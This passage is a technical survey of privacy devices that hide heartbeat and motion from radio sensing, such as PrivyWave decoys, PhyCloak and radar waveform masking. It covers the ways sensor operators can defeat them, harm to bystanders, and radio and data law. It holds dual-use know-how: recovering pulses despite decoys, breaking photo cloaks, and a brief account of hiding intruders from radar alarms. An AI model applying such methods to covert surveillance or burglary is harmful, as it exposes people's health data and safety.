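| Rate seen | z | Weight | Probability of being real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 bpm | 1.8 | 0.198 | 19% |
| 65 bpm | 0.6 | 0.835 | 81% |
| 79 bpm | 3.4 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
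| 101 bpm | 7.8 | below 0.001 | practically 0% |

The operator picks 65 and has an 81 percent chance of being right, instead of 25 percent. The example somewhat favours the operator, because the true rate is close to the expected one. Choosing the rate nearest to 62 succeeds about 68 percent of the time, averaged over all pulses from this distribution, with three decoys drawn uniformly between 50 and 110 bpm. Even against a stranger, an operator who uses only the average and spread of the Fitbit data succeeds in a little over half of cases.

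A badly chosen range can be even worse. The paper suggests 60 to 100 bpm, although two of its sample decoys, 53 and 101, fall outside that range. If a device kept to it, an operator who knew the design would recognise any rate below 60 as the real one. Roughly a quarter of adults have a resting pulse that low.

If the decoys are drawn from the wearer's own distribution, 62 ± 5 bpm, the proof holds and the outsider's success rate returns to 25 percent. But the decoys then differ from the pulse by only 5.6 bpm on average, which makes the authorised sensor's task harder.

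### What the filter takes away

Gao and colleagues prove that the authorised sensor always recovers the pulse, but their proof treats a recording as a list of numbers in which the same number can appear twice. If the pulse and one decoy are both 75 bpm, the list contains 75 twice, and the sensor removes one and keeps the other. A real filter would remove all movement near 75 bpm, including the heartbeat.

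A decoy that lands close to the wearer's pulse can also cause the pulse to be filtered out. If each filter removes everything within 2 bpm of its decoy, about the least that a 30-second recording allows, three decoys drawn uniformly between 60 and 100 bpm will remove a pulse in the middle of that range 27 percent of the time. If the decoys are drawn from the wearer's own distribution of heart rates, this happens about half the time. The bedside radar would then find no pulse in a healthy person and might call an ambulance. The device could replace any decoy that lands too close, but it would have to measure the pulse first, and PrivyWave's pad has no sensor. Longer recordings allow narrower filters, but only up to a point, because a real pulse varies over time.

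Decoy rates closer to the real pulse rate are harder for an informed operator to dismiss, but also harder for the authorised sensor to filter out.

The proof also covers only a single set of rates. An operator who watches the same person over several sessions can compare the rates from each. The decoy rates jump around if the key changes each session and stay fixed if it doesn't, whereas the resting pulse drifts slightly in either case.

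It also assumes that the sensor measures only the rate. A recording also contains the shape, variation and breathing-related changes described in the previous section, which can only give the operator more information. If such a feature triples the odds that 65 bpm is the real pulse in the example above, the probability rises from 81 to 93 percent. The threat model also excludes active probing, such as startling the wearer to see which rhythm speeds up.

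### Thirteen people and a kitchen

Gao and colleagues tested the device on 13 people aged 22 to 35. Each person sat about 30 cm from a 77 GHz radar or a sonar, with the pad in a chest pocket. The team took six 30-second recordings per person with each sensor, while a chest strap measured the true pulse. They analysed every recording twice, with and without the key, so any difference between the two results comes from the filters alone.

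| Sensor | MAE without the key | MAE with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 21.3 bpm | 5.8 bpm |
| Sonar | 42.0 bpm | 9.7 bpm |

The gap is large and statistically significant for both sensors, but the errors without the key are those of an operator who suspects nothing. The study used ordinary heart-rate software, which measures the average interval between peaks, without adapting it to the decoys. The average sonar error of 42 bpm suggests that the software counted peaks from several rhythms as heartbeats rather than settling on one decoy, since none of the sample decoy rates (53, 79 and 101 bpm) is more than 35 bpm from a pulse of 66. An operator who listed the four rates in the earlier example and chose one at random would be off by 15.5 bpm on average. One who expected a pulse of 62 ± 5 bpm and chose 65 would have an expected error of only 2.3 bpm. The study did not test either kind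 of operator.

The errors with the key are also rather high for a monitor that somebody depends on. Both exceed the 5 bpm limit for consumer devices, and the radar was off by 17.2 bpm for one participant. Gao and colleagues report no recordings with the pad switched off, so it is unclear how much of this error comes from the decoys and how much from the sensors themselves.

Further radar tests with one participant compared three rooms:

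| Room | Reported error without the key | Reported error with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 6.0 bpm | 0.3 bpm |
| Office | 9.4 bpm | 3.6 bpm |
| Kitchen | 0.8 bpm | 1.0 bpm |

In the kitchen the outsider did as well as the authorised sensor, and the paper does not explain why. The paper labels its figures mean absolute errors and gives the outsider's error in the kitchen as 0.8 bpm, with a standard deviation of 4.5 bpm. But six absolute errors that average 0.8 cannot have a standard deviation above about 2. The figures are probably averages of signed errors, in which readings that are too high cancel readings that are too low. If so, the outsider's typical error in the kitchen was perhaps 3 or 4 bpm, and the device did protect the wearer a little. It still failed, because readings that close to the true rate reveal most of what an operator would want to know.

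Protection also varied with position. At 60 cm the reported errors were 16.3 bpm without the key and 0.7 bpm with it, but at 150 cm they were 4.3 and 2.7 bpm. With the participant turned 30 degrees to one side, the outsider's error was lower than the authorised sensor's, at 3.3 bpm against 5.0 bpm. All the tests kept the sensor within 60 degrees of straight ahead. The proof assumes that no sensor can separate the pad from the heart. However, a radar behind the wearer might record the heartbeat with hardly any decoy, because the body hides the pocket from that side.

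### A relay that keeps the clean signal

*PhyCloak* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) favours one sensor without a shared key by placing it inside the device that causes the disturbance. The device receives Wi-Fi signals and immediately retransmits them with a changed strength, phase and frequency shift. It picks new random values about every tenth of a second, between packets where possible. An ordinary Wi-Fi receiver treats the relayed copy as one more reflection and decodes its data as usual. A gesture-sensing receiver picks up the random changes on top of those caused by gestures.

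The relay has to transmit and receive at the same time, so it subtracts its own transmission from what it receives. It passes the remaining, undistorted signal to the attached sensor. The subtraction depends on how the relay's signal travels from its transmitting antenna to its receiving antenna, and a person walking nearby changes that path within about 100 milliseconds. The relay therefore keeps measuring the path with a short square-wave signal designed to work while other devices are transmitting.

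Qiao and colleagues built the system from software-defined radios and tested it in a 5-by-7-metre laboratory with a sensor that recognised five gestures, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. An outsider's sensor was right 93 percent of the time without the relay and 20 to 65 percent with it, depending on whether obstacles blocked the relay's signal. The attached sensor was right 87 to 91 percent of the time. When the team replaced the square wave with a conventional measuring signal, the attached sensor did no better than guessing, so the selectivity depends entirely on the subtraction.

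PhyCloak's relay offered no protection once it was 1.7 times as far from the outsider's sensor as the Wi-Fi transmitter was. Qiao and colleagues designed it only against sensors with a single antenna, because a sensor with several could be used to find the direction the relayed copy comes from. It also serves only one authorised sensor. *MIMOCrypt* (2023) calls that arrangement "selfish" and proposes that the Wi-Fi transmitter encrypt the channel measurement, so that several authorised users can sense while eavesdroppers cannot.

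*PriSense* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) similarly protects vital signs by masking the known training signal from which Wi-Fi receivers compute their CSI. *Sensing-Secure ISAC* (Han, Meng and Masouros, 2025) describes how an eavesdropper can get round such methods by aiming one antenna at the transmitter and another at the person. If the transmitter multiplies its training signal x by a secret mask m, the first antenna records mx and the second records hmx, where h is the effect of the path via the person. Dividing the second recording by the first cancels the mask and gives h. The same attack should work against GRAW, which also relies on the receiver not knowing what the router actually sent.

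### Radars that disguise their own signal

A radar can also make its echoes useless to eavesdroppers. Tao and Petropulu (2025), in *Antenna Selection for Enhancing Privacy in Radar-Based Vital Sign Monitoring Systems*, propose a radar with 16 antennas that switches to a different subset for each of its 100 samples a second. Each subset shifts the phase of the beam by its own amount, so an eavesdropper who picks up the echo measures

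φ(t) = 4πR(t)/λ − φ_s(t)

where R is the movement of the chest and φ_s the shift from the switching. The authorised receiver knows the sequence of subsets and adds φ_s back.

Greater variation in φ_s hides the heartbeat better. Tao and Petropulu prove that the variance of φ_s is greatest when the radar uses only the two subsets with the most extreme shifts, each half the time. The variance is then a quarter of the squared difference between the two shifts. In their simulations, the peaks for breathing and heartbeat disappeared from the eavesdropper's spectrum.

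At this optimum, however, an eavesdropper could recover the chest movement without the key. The simulated movements change the phase by less than 0.3 radians in total, so if the two shifts are 1.5 radians apart and the noise is low, the eavesdropper's samples fall into two separate bands, and sliding one band onto the other restores the movement. The simulated eavesdropper only looked for the highest peaks in the spectrum, so the simulations did not test this attack. The paper's other pattern uses many subsets equally often and would be much harder to sort. Rutgers' *Enhancing Privacy in Radar-Based Vital Sign Monitoring via Non-Linear FMCW Waveforms* describes an earlier design by the same researchers, also based on simulations, that bends the radar's chirp according to secret parameters.

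Han, Meng and Masouros use the transmitted signal to create false targets, or ghosts, in integrated sensing and communication (ISAC), where a network uses one signal for both data and sensing. In one of their designs, every fourth frequency band carries 13 times the power of the others. An eavesdropper who compares the echo with a recording of the transmission sees three ghosts beside each real target, each with 56 percent of the target's power. The authorised receiver has an exact copy of the transmitted signal and divides the echo by it, which removes the ghosts. But dividing by the weak bands amplifies their noise, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 7.6 dB. Designs with fainter ghosts lose 3.6 to 4.8 dB.

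The simulated targets were 24 to 180 metres away. The method would do little to hide a pulse, because each ghost is a copy of the real echo. Its phase follows the same chest movement, so an eavesdropper could read the heart rate from any ghost. In *Waveform Randomization for Secure ISAC*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) object more generally that ghosts leave the true echo in place, so an eavesdropper can pick it out through long observation. Their method scrambles the sensing signal with a key that cooperating base stations share, and adds noise that those stations can remove.

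In a follow-up, *Waveform Randomization for Secure ISAC Against Informed Eavesdroppers* (2026), the same team criticises earlier waveform schemes because they were tested mostly against eavesdroppers who did not know the design. The team gave their simulated eavesdropper the rules for making keys and a neural network trained on them. When keys shared a reusable structure, the network could identify the underlying sequence even though the eavesdropper could not decode the signal. The network failed against keys expanded from a secret seed, at least within the training budget the team allowed.

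These radar schemes all protect a transmission that the authorised system controls. They do nothing against an employer who hides a separate radar in a computer, because that radar sends its own signal and has an exact record of it.

| Scheme | What only the authorised sensor has | Affects a sensor with its own transmitter? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivyWave | The decoy rates | Yes | Built, tested on 13 people |
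| PhyCloak | The signal before distortion | Yes, on the relay's frequencies | Built, tested on five gestures |
| Antenna switching | The sequence of subsets | No | Simulated |
| Non-linear chirps | The shape of the chirp | No | Simulated |
| Ghost targets | The exact transmitted signal | No | Simulated |
| Keyed waveforms | The key and the added noise | No | Simulated |

An authorised sensor may also collect more than its user intended. A breathing monitor, for instance, records details of a person's breathing that can identify them. *Adaptive Attribute-Decoupled Encryption for Trusted Respiratory Monitoring in Resource-Limited Consumer Healthcare* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that separates the recording into components and adds noise to those that could identify the person, while keeping the breathing readable. The method edits data the radar has already collected,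 so it works only if whoever runs the radar agrees to use it.

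## How sensor operators can recover the hidden signal

An operator who lacks PrivyWave's key may not be able to pick out the real pulse today, but they can keep the recording and try again later. They can wait for a better model, or buy the same device and study it. The wearer, however, has to choose the motor's rate or the panel's settings before the sensor records anything, and cannot change the recording afterwards.

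Saving the raw signal takes little storage. A radar that records the echo at 256 distances 50 times a second, at eight bytes per value, produces about 3 gigabytes in eight hours. However, an operator who kept only the final heart rates cannot reprocess the signal.

### What happened to cloaked photographs

*Fawkes* (2020) introduced a similar defence against face recognition, a tool that slightly alters, or cloaks, people's photographs before they post them. If a company trains a face recogniser on the cloaked photos, the recogniser should fail on new, unaltered pictures of the same person. By April 2021 people had downloaded the tool about 500,000 times.

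In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. Against one older recogniser, cloaking raised the error rate from 8 percent to between 55 and 77 percent. The team then cloaked other people's photos with the same public tools and retrained the recogniser on them. Its error rate for people who had cloaked their photos fell to its rate for everyone else.

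An operator could also overcome Fawkes's cloaks without retraining, by waiting for a newer recogniser. MagFace, published eight months after Fawkes, resisted the cloaks without any special preparation. Updating Fawkes did not help people who had already posted photos. When all of a person's photos carried the new version's cloak, one recogniser was wrong every time, but when half carried the old cloak, it was wrong only 6 percent of the time.

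Breaking the cloak on a photo exposes a person for longer than recovering the pulse behind a false heartbeat. A face changes so slowly that a photo taken at 20 can identify someone at 30, so one broken cloak exposes the person for years. A recovered pulse shows how the wearer's heart behaved during one recording, and the wearer can use a different decoy next time. However, a few recovered recordings reveal the wearer's usual resting rate, which makes future decoys easier to reject.

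Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that timing favours people who alter their appearance in front of the camera, because the recogniser's owner has to commit to a model first. This is true of a door lock, which has to accept or reject someone on the spot, but not of an employer who stores raw radar data and can run a newer model on it later.

### Retraining the model

The usual way to harden a network is adversarial training, which solves

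minimise over θ: E [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a recording, y for its correct label and δ for a perturbation within a fixed budget. The inner step finds the perturbation that does the most damage to the current network. The outer step adjusts the weights so that it does less.

In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) tested this and another defence on five kinds of network. They used two Wi-Fi datasets for recognising activities and two for identifying people. In each pair, one dataset came from a laboratory and the other from ordinary homes and offices. They added perturbations ranging from 1 to 56 percent of the signal's amplitude to the CSI on a computer, without transmitting anything.

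They also measured how much a perturbation loses when it has to resemble something a real radio channel could produce. After each optimisation step, they spread the perturbation over neighbouring frequencies, smoothed it over time and matched it to the way the antennas' signals normally vary together. They also penalised perturbed recordings that looked unlike genuine ones. The average success rates against activity recognition were as follows:

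| Perturbation | Laboratory, unconstrained | Laboratory, constrained | Homes and offices, unconstrained | Homes and offices, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each recording on the target model | 53.5% | 27.1% | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Universal | 59.1% | 30.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |
| Computed on a surrogate model | 8.8% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |

The last row is the closest to the position of someone hiding from an unknown operator. Its constrained rates are very low even though the operator has not defended the model, but they are averages that include perturbations too faint to have any effect. At the largest budget, surrogates gave success rates of 14.5 and 22.1 percent, averaged over constrained and unconstrained perturbations. GRAW did much better using perturbations of about that strength or more and a policy trained for the task, so the rates in the table are not an upper limit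 for every method.

In the white-box tests on identification, the perturbation had to make the model output a particular wrong name, as an impostor would want. It succeeded 2 to 8 percent of the time, which made identification seem far harder to disrupt. A person who wants to stay anonymous needs only some wrong name, which is easier to produce.

Randomised smoothing, the other defence, adds random noise to many copies of a recording, runs the network on each and reports the most common answer. It comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies gives the winning answer, no perturbation shorter than

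R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.99, R is 2.33σ. That is a small distance in a recording with many numbers. One laboratory recording contains 85,500 values, so the noise itself has a length of about σ × √85,500 = 292σ, more than a hundred times the guaranteed distance.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained both defences with perturbations or noise at about 10 percent of the signal's amplitude, then attacked the networks with perturbations at 32 percent. Without a defence, the five networks had average F1 scores of 97.0 on the laboratory activities and 87.0 on those from homes and offices. F1 scores combine missed and false detections and are only roughly comparable with the accuracies below.

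| Defence | Laboratory, undisturbed | Laboratory, under attack | Homes and offices, undisturbed | Homes and offices, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 36.3% | 84.4% | 9.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 93.7% | 28.6% | 77.8% | 22.5% |

An operator therefore loses two or three points on undisturbed recordings with adversarial training, and between three and nine with smoothing. Neither defence restores reliable activity recognition. However, the attack in this test was much stronger than the training had prepared the networks for, and it was computed using the defended network's weights, which a person in a room does not have.

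The results also varied widely between networks. In the laboratory data, adversarially trained networks averaged 36.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 41 points. Before any defence, perturbations misled the simplest network in 4 percent of laboratory recordings and a transformer in 61 percent, so choosing a simple network may help an operator as much as either defence.

Adversarial training adds no delay once training is over, because the network stays the same size. Smoothing multiplies the running time by the number of noisy copies. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimate that, on a small device, the simplest network takes 1.12 milliseconds per laboratory activity recording and a small convolutional network takes 446 milliseconds. With 100 copies run one after another, the simplest network would take 0.11 seconds and the convolutional network 45 seconds. A 45-second delay is too long for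 a live alarm but acceptable for an operator who analyses the recordings overnight.

Retraining should be easier against a worn motor than against these digital perturbations. Adversarial training has to prepare a network for perturbations computed specifically against it, whereas a motor's motion varies only in rate and amplitude. An operator can use the formula for the motor's echo in *Anti-Sensing* to add thousands of simulated motors to clean recordings, then train a network to recover the heart rate from them. Nobody has published such a test on the motor. The wearer can respond by replacing the steady oscillation with recorded heartbeats, which the network has not been trained to treat as decoys, but this works only until the operator adds them to the training data as well.

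### Finding the disturbance and subtracting it

An operator can also check each recording for signs of tampering without changing the model. *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NoiFi, a detector that uses the dependence of digital perturbations on exact alignment. In the earlier example of 1,000 radar samples, randomly shuffling the changes removed almost all of their effect. Shuffling ordinary noise makes little difference because its effect doesn't depend on such alignment.

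NoiFi passes the recording through an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild clean recordings from noisy ones, and subtracts the rebuilt version from the recording to get the residual noise. The detector shuffles this residual into five random orders, feeds the unshuffled and shuffled versions through most of the target classifier, and compares the 512 numbers that come out for each. If the numbers for the unshuffled residual are far from those for the shuffled versions, NoiFi flags the recording.

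Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi on seven human activities and eight movements of a robot arm. They report an area under the ROC curve between 0.94 and 1. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed recording gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. With the threshold set to flag fewer than 1 percent of ordinary recordings, NoiFi caught 84 to 100 percent of perturbed recordings for most kinds of perturbation, but only 45 percent of those made with the one-step gradient method on the human activities. Each check took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

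The NoiFi study also included an opponent who knew the detector and optimised the perturbation to lower the detector's suspicion score. The more weight this opponent gave to avoiding detection, the less often the perturbations fooled the classifier, and NoiFi still caught nearly all of those that did. This is better evidence than most detectors have. But every perturbation in the study was digital, and the perturbation from a motor does not depend on being finely matched to a network's weights. The autoencoder might treat a motor's strong, regular rhythm as part of the clean signal and leave it out of the residual.

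For a physical decoy, a check on the movement itself is more promising, because it can lead directly to the true pulse. Suppose that x(t) is the movement the radar recovers. The operator looks for the steady rhythm that explains most of it by choosing r, a and b to minimise

Σ [ x(t) − a · cos(2πrt) − b · sin(2πrt) ]²

and subtracts the result. If the motor runs at 98 bpm and the heart at 86, removing the rhythm at 98 leaves the heart's peak as the larger of the two. The operator does not need a key because the motor's own regularity gives away its rate. Subtracting a single steady rhythm removes an ideal motor almost completely, but it leaves part of a real heartbeat behind because the intervals between beats vary. The size of the remainder therefore helps to show which rhythm belongs to the machine. A real servo motor jerks, but if the jerks repeat with every cycle, the operator can subtract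 an average cycle instead.

The wearer can vary the beats so that no single rhythm fits them, but this lowers the peak. Operators of Wi-Fi sensors can also use the limits that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes imposed on their perturbations as checks. A channel that changes abruptly at one frequency but not at neighbouring frequencies is unlikely to be responding to a body.

Detection can harm the wearer even when the operator cannot recover the hidden signal. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that found cloaked photographs with 99.8 percent precision and recall, and warned that the police might single out people who use such tools. An employer could likewise single out anyone whose radar trace shows signs of a motor.

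### Separating the device from the chest

Subtraction is unnecessary if the radar can record the device and the chest separately. By the c/(2B) rule, this requires a gap between them of 3 × 10⁸ / (2 × 3.07 × 10⁹) m = 4.9 cm for the 3.07 GHz bandwidth radar in PrivyWave's tests, and 8.8 cm for the 1.7 GHz bandwidth radars in the sleep study. The 9 mm range bins in *Anti-Sensing* do not reduce the required gap, because they only describe how finely the software samples an echo that is several centimetres wide.

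Whether a device falls into the same cell as the chest depends on how the person wears it. PrivyWave's pad moves about 30 mm when fully inflated, Gao and colleagues report. For the wrist, the distances in this table are examples:

| Device | Distance in front of the chest | 1.7 GHz radar | 3.07 GHz radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket pad, flat | 1 cm | Same cell | Same cell |
| Pocket pad, inflated | 4 cm | Same cell | Same cell, but close to the limit |
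| Wrist held against the chest | 5 cm | Same cell | Borderline |
| Wrist held in front of the chest | 10 cm | Just separable | Separable |

A pocket is therefore a much better place for the pad than a wrist. The advantage shrinks as bandwidth grows, since a radar with 5 GHz of bandwidth could separate objects 3 cm apart. The limits are not sharp, because a real chest is curved and spreads its echo over more than one range cell. This spread can also help the operator. For example, if the pad's echo is weak at the abdomen, a sensitive radar could use the smaller heartbeat signal there.

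The operator can also use angle to separate two objects at equal distances. A row of N antennas spaced half a wavelength apart can distinguish directions about 2/N radians apart. The radar in PrivyWave's tests had two transmitting and four receiving antennas, which can work together like a row of eight, so its limit is about 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees. At 30 cm, the distance in the user study, it could separate objects about 7.5 cm apart sideways, enough in principle to tell a chest pocket from the other side of the chest. At 1 metre the limit is 25 cm. Separating a pocket from a point 10 cm to its side would take about 20 antennas at 1 metre and about 60 at 3 metres.

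PrivyWave assumes that no sensor can separate the pad from the heart, but its threat model allows the operator any number of antennas, and a large enough array would separate them. Gao and colleagues suggest building actuators into fabric or shirt buttons, mainly for comfort. Spreading the false movement over the whole torso would also make it harder for the operator to find an undisturbed patch of body. A panel like the one Zivanovic and colleagues built cannot do this because it is not on the body.

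### Adding a second kind of sensor

PrivyWave's pad falsifies both sonar and radar readings, so combining them adds little. An operator gains more from a sensor that measures something the device does not affect. A motor on the wrist, for example, does not change the colour of the wearer's face, so a camera can still measure their pulse there. For the actuator that imitates another person's chest movements, DeFusco reports that its developers suggest comparing the chest signal with small vibrations of the face.

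The second sensor can be quite inaccurate, because the operator only uses it to choose between the rates that the radar has found. Take the earlier example of a radar that shows rhythms at 53, 65, 79 and 101 bpm, of which 65 is real. Suppose that a camera's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 bpm. The operator picks the radar rate closest to the camera's reading, which keeps the radar's greater precision. This choice is right whenever the camera reads between 59 and 72 bpm, which happens about 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Averaging five independent camera readings raises the success rate above 99 percent.

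The defender can try to deceive both sensors at once. Geng and colleagues describe objects that use known tricks against radar, lidar and cameras to mislead systems that combine data from all three. Those objects are static, and most work of this kind concerns self-driving cars. Hiding a pulse would require something harder, such as a light that changes the apparent colour of the face in time with the motor. If the two false rhythms fall out of sync, the operator can detect the deception from the mismatch.

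How much a second sensor helps depends on where the operator is. An employer can put a camera in the same computer as the radar. A neighbour sensing through a wall cannot see a face, so any second sensor must also work through the wall.

### Startling the wearer

PrivyWave's proof does not cover operators who provoke a reaction, and Gao and colleagues concede that the device is vulnerable to them. A sudden noise can speed up a person's heart but does not affect a pump that follows a fixed key, so an operator could use the difference to pick out the real heartbeat.

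One noise may not be enough to reveal a reaction. Suppose it raises the pulse by 12 bpm for ten seconds. The average over a 30-second window rises by only 4 bpm, and if readings also vary by about 4 bpm by chance, the operator cannot be sure what caused the rise. Averaging the responses to 16 noises reduces the chance variation to about 1 bpm, which makes the reaction easy to see. An operator who can use shorter windows needs fewer repetitions.

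An operator may be able to use events that happen anyway, which would avoid the suspicion raised by sixteen loud bangs. An employer knows when a meeting starts, when a critical email arrives and when somebody has just climbed the stairs. The employer can line up the stored recordings with a calendar and look for the rhythm that tends to speed up at those times. This is slower than deliberately startling the wearer, but the wearer would have no way of noticing it.

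Random changes in the decoys' rates would not help much, because they would not coincide with the events and would average out. If the decoys instead copied every rise and fall in the wearer's pulse, the operator could not tell which of the four rhythms was real, but would still see the moments of stress. A decoy that uses a microphone to respond to loud noises avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of event its designer thought of.

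### Testing against an operator who adapts

The published errors for the wrist motor and PrivyWave come from heart-rate methods that did not account for the decoy. A fair test would give the operator the device's design, except for the wearer's secret settings or key, and let them record the device on other people beforehand. The designers should finalize the device before a separate team chooses the analysis. That team should have no limit on computing time and should tune the analysis on people who are not in the final test.

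The operator's team needs raw data from a good sensor, with a wide bandwidth and many antennas, placed in several positions around the wearer. Sessions should last for hours and continue over several days, so that the team can accumulate evidence and learn the wearer's usual rate. They should include stairs, conversation and sudden noises. One version of the test should add a camera. If the designers then improve the device, the operator's team should try again, and both sets of results should be reported.

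The test should measure what the operator learns. Average error alone would hide the failures of a device that fails in two windows out of five, so the test should also report how often the operator finds the true rate, whether they can detect a rise in it, and how often they notice the device at a stated false-alarm rate. The baseline is a guess from age and population averages, made without a sensor. A device succeeds if it leaves the operator no better informed than that guess.

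A later method may recover the signal even if today's methods fail. One cloak passed its first test in 2020 but was of little use a year later. The designers should therefore also publish the raw recordings, with the volunteers' consent, so that other researchers can keep trying to recover the signal.

Finally, the test needs more people. If an operator failed against all five wearers of the wrist motor, the same method could still work on up to 45 percent of the population, at 95 percent confidence. With PrivyWave's 13 participants, the limit would be 21 percent. To bring it below 5 percent, the operator would have to fail against all wearers in a test of 59.

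## Harm to others, misuse and the law

A perturbation can mislead people other than the operator. A metasurface beside a router, or an extra transmitter in a hallway, changes radio signals that neighbours, visitors and the rest of the household also use. Few of them will know the device is there.

### Effects on bystanders

How far the effect spreads depends on the method. A worn motor mainly changes the echo from its own distance, so a radar watching a patient in the next flat can usually exclude it. A router running GRAW alters the channel estimate of every device that relies on its packets, including any fall detector the household wants to keep. At a setting where 96.3 percent of packets arrive intact, the router must also send about 4 percent more packets to deliver the same data, which leaves less airtime for neighbours on the same channel. A separate transmitter can do more damage,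 because Wi-Fi devices do not send while they detect another strong signal on their channel, and a signal that never pauses can stop them from sending at all.

Ordinary jammers can cause serious harm. In 2014 the FCC, the American communications regulator, proposed fining a Florida commuter $48,000 for running a phone jammer in his car. The FCC said the jammer interfered with phone service along a stretch of motorway and disrupted police and other emergency communications, apparently for up to two years. The privacy devices described earlier are weaker, but some would be harder to find. As Chen and colleagues point out, a passive metasurface has no carrier signal of its own to trace, so its effects look like ordinary fading, an obstacle or faulty hardware.

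### Missing and false readings

Han and colleagues distinguish jamming, which can leave a sensor unable to detect anything, from forgery, which makes it detect something that isn't there. Forgery can be more dangerous for a patient, because a decoy believable enough to protect someone from a spy can also hide a medical emergency and so kill the patient. For example, a bedside radar might sound an alarm if the pulse leaves the range from 45 to 120 bpm, or if there has been no reading for a minute. If the patient's heart starts racing at 150 bpm while noise is blocking the radar, the missing reading triggers the alarm within a minute and a carer comes. If the radar is following a decoy at 72 bpm instead, no alarm sounds.

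Missing readings do a different kind of harm by setting off false alarms. If a neighbour's device interrupts the radar five times a night, the carer gets more than 1,800 false alarms a year and may well switch the alarm off.

Noise can produce a wrong reading instead of a missing one, because many sensing models must output a result. A classifier that can only choose between walking, sitting and falling will report a disturbed fall as one of the other two, and one model in GRAW's tests missed almost every fall. Heart-rate software that averages the intervals between peaks can also turn noise into a number. A monitor fails safely only if its maker has added a check on signal quality and an alarm that goes off when the signal fails that check.

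Letting authorised sensors remove a decoy's signal protects only patients whose monitors have the key, which a hospital or a neighbour's carer would not have. For anyone whose life depends on the reading, skin electrodes are safer than radar because they measure the heart's electrical activity, which a decoy's motor or panel does not imitate.

### Hiding from an alarm

Some security systems use radar to detect intruders, so a method that hides a resident from a spy can also hide a burglar from an alarm. Akinwale, Gao and colleagues, in *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection* (2025), hid people and robots from a commercial millimetre-wave radar, indoors and outdoors, using equipment that cost less than $100. Earlier methods typically needed software-defined radios costing thousands of dollars.

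Akinwale and colleagues' attack on radar intruder detection worked only with some radar settings. It also assumed that the intruder knew the radar's position and how its detection software was configured. They proposed defences but did not study alarms that combine radar with other sensors, which would probably be harder to defeat. Chen and colleagues describe a metasurface called RIStealth that also defeats indoor intruder detection, but they note that few incidents outside research have been publicly documented.

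A designer cannot build a reflector that works only for people who have a right to be in the room, but some perturbations are much less useful to a burglar than others. An alarm that measures a pulse of 72 bpm instead of 65 has still detected a person, so a pulse decoy barely helps an intruder. Methods that hide movement or presence carry more risk. Someone could also simulate movement to trigger an alarm repeatedly until the owner stops responding.

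### Radio law

American law bans radio jammers and makes no exception for privacy. The FCC (2020) warns that the ban applies in homes, vehicles, classrooms and businesses, and that it protects authorised communications, including police radar. The Communications Act requires authorisation to operate a transmitter and bans making, importing, selling or operating jammers. Section 333 of the Act, as quoted by the FCC, also forbids anyone to "willfully or maliciously interfere with or cause interference to any radio communications" of a licensed or authorised station. Offenders risk fines, seizure of the equipment and prison.

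These rules fit some perturbations much better than others:

| Method | Does it emit radio waves of its own? | Likely position under US interference law |
|---|---|---|
| A separate transmitter that disrupts a sensor | Yes | Unlawful if it deliberately interferes with an authorised device |
| Altered packets from one's own router | Yes, but in packets the router would send anyway | Unsettled |
| A switched passive reflector | No | Unsettled |
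| A worn motor or air-filled pad | No | Very probably lawful |

The closest precedent for altered packets involves the hotel company Marriott, which disconnected guests from their personal hot spots by sending Wi-Fi protocol packets instead of noise. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau treated this as unlawful interference, and Marriott paid $600,000 to settle the case in 2014. The FCC's *WARNING* (2015), a notice about Wi-Fi blocking, acknowledges that a hotel industry petition questions the Bureau's reading of section 333. The Bureau said it would keep to that reading unless the full Commission decided otherwise.

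A household that runs GRAW disconnects nobody and changes only its own packets. An eavesdropper who only listens to those packets may have no communication of their own for the household to interfere with. The household's position is weaker if a guest's connection suffers. Modified firmware could also breach the FCC's rules against operating unauthorised devices if it makes the router transmit in ways that its equipment approval does not cover.

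Section 333 forbids causing interference but does not name a method, so it may apply to passive reflectors. Someone who sets a panel to cut off a neighbour's Wi-Fi could plausibly be breaking the law. IRShield barely changed the share of packets lost, so a case against its user would depend on whether disturbing a motion sensor counts as interfering with "radio communications". The FCC's mention of police radar suggests that sensing can count, but its warnings about jamming do not discuss reflectors. RF-Protect's reflector and active metasurfaces amplify the signal, which makes them more like transmitters.

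If a covert radar's manufacturer obtained the necessary approval, the radar could count as an authorised station and may be legally protected, even while its owner uses it to spy. A person who jams it to stop a breach of privacy law might therefore break radio law.

In the European Union, the Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 requires radio equipment to use the spectrum without causing harmful interference. A jammer cannot meet that requirement, so nobody can lawfully sell one as ordinary radio equipment. National laws set most of the rules and penalties for using one. The directive covers products that intentionally emit or receive radio waves to communicate or to determine an object's position or movement, so it applies to radar but not to a motor. A passive panel that only reflects other people's signals is harder to classify, as it is in the United States.

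### Law on the sensing side

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. Weeks of pulse readings linked to a named employee would very probably count as health data, but a single motion alert probably would not. The GDPR gives biometric data the same protection only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. That protection would therefore cover data in a system that recognises residents from how they disturb a Wi-Fi signal, but not in one that only counts them.

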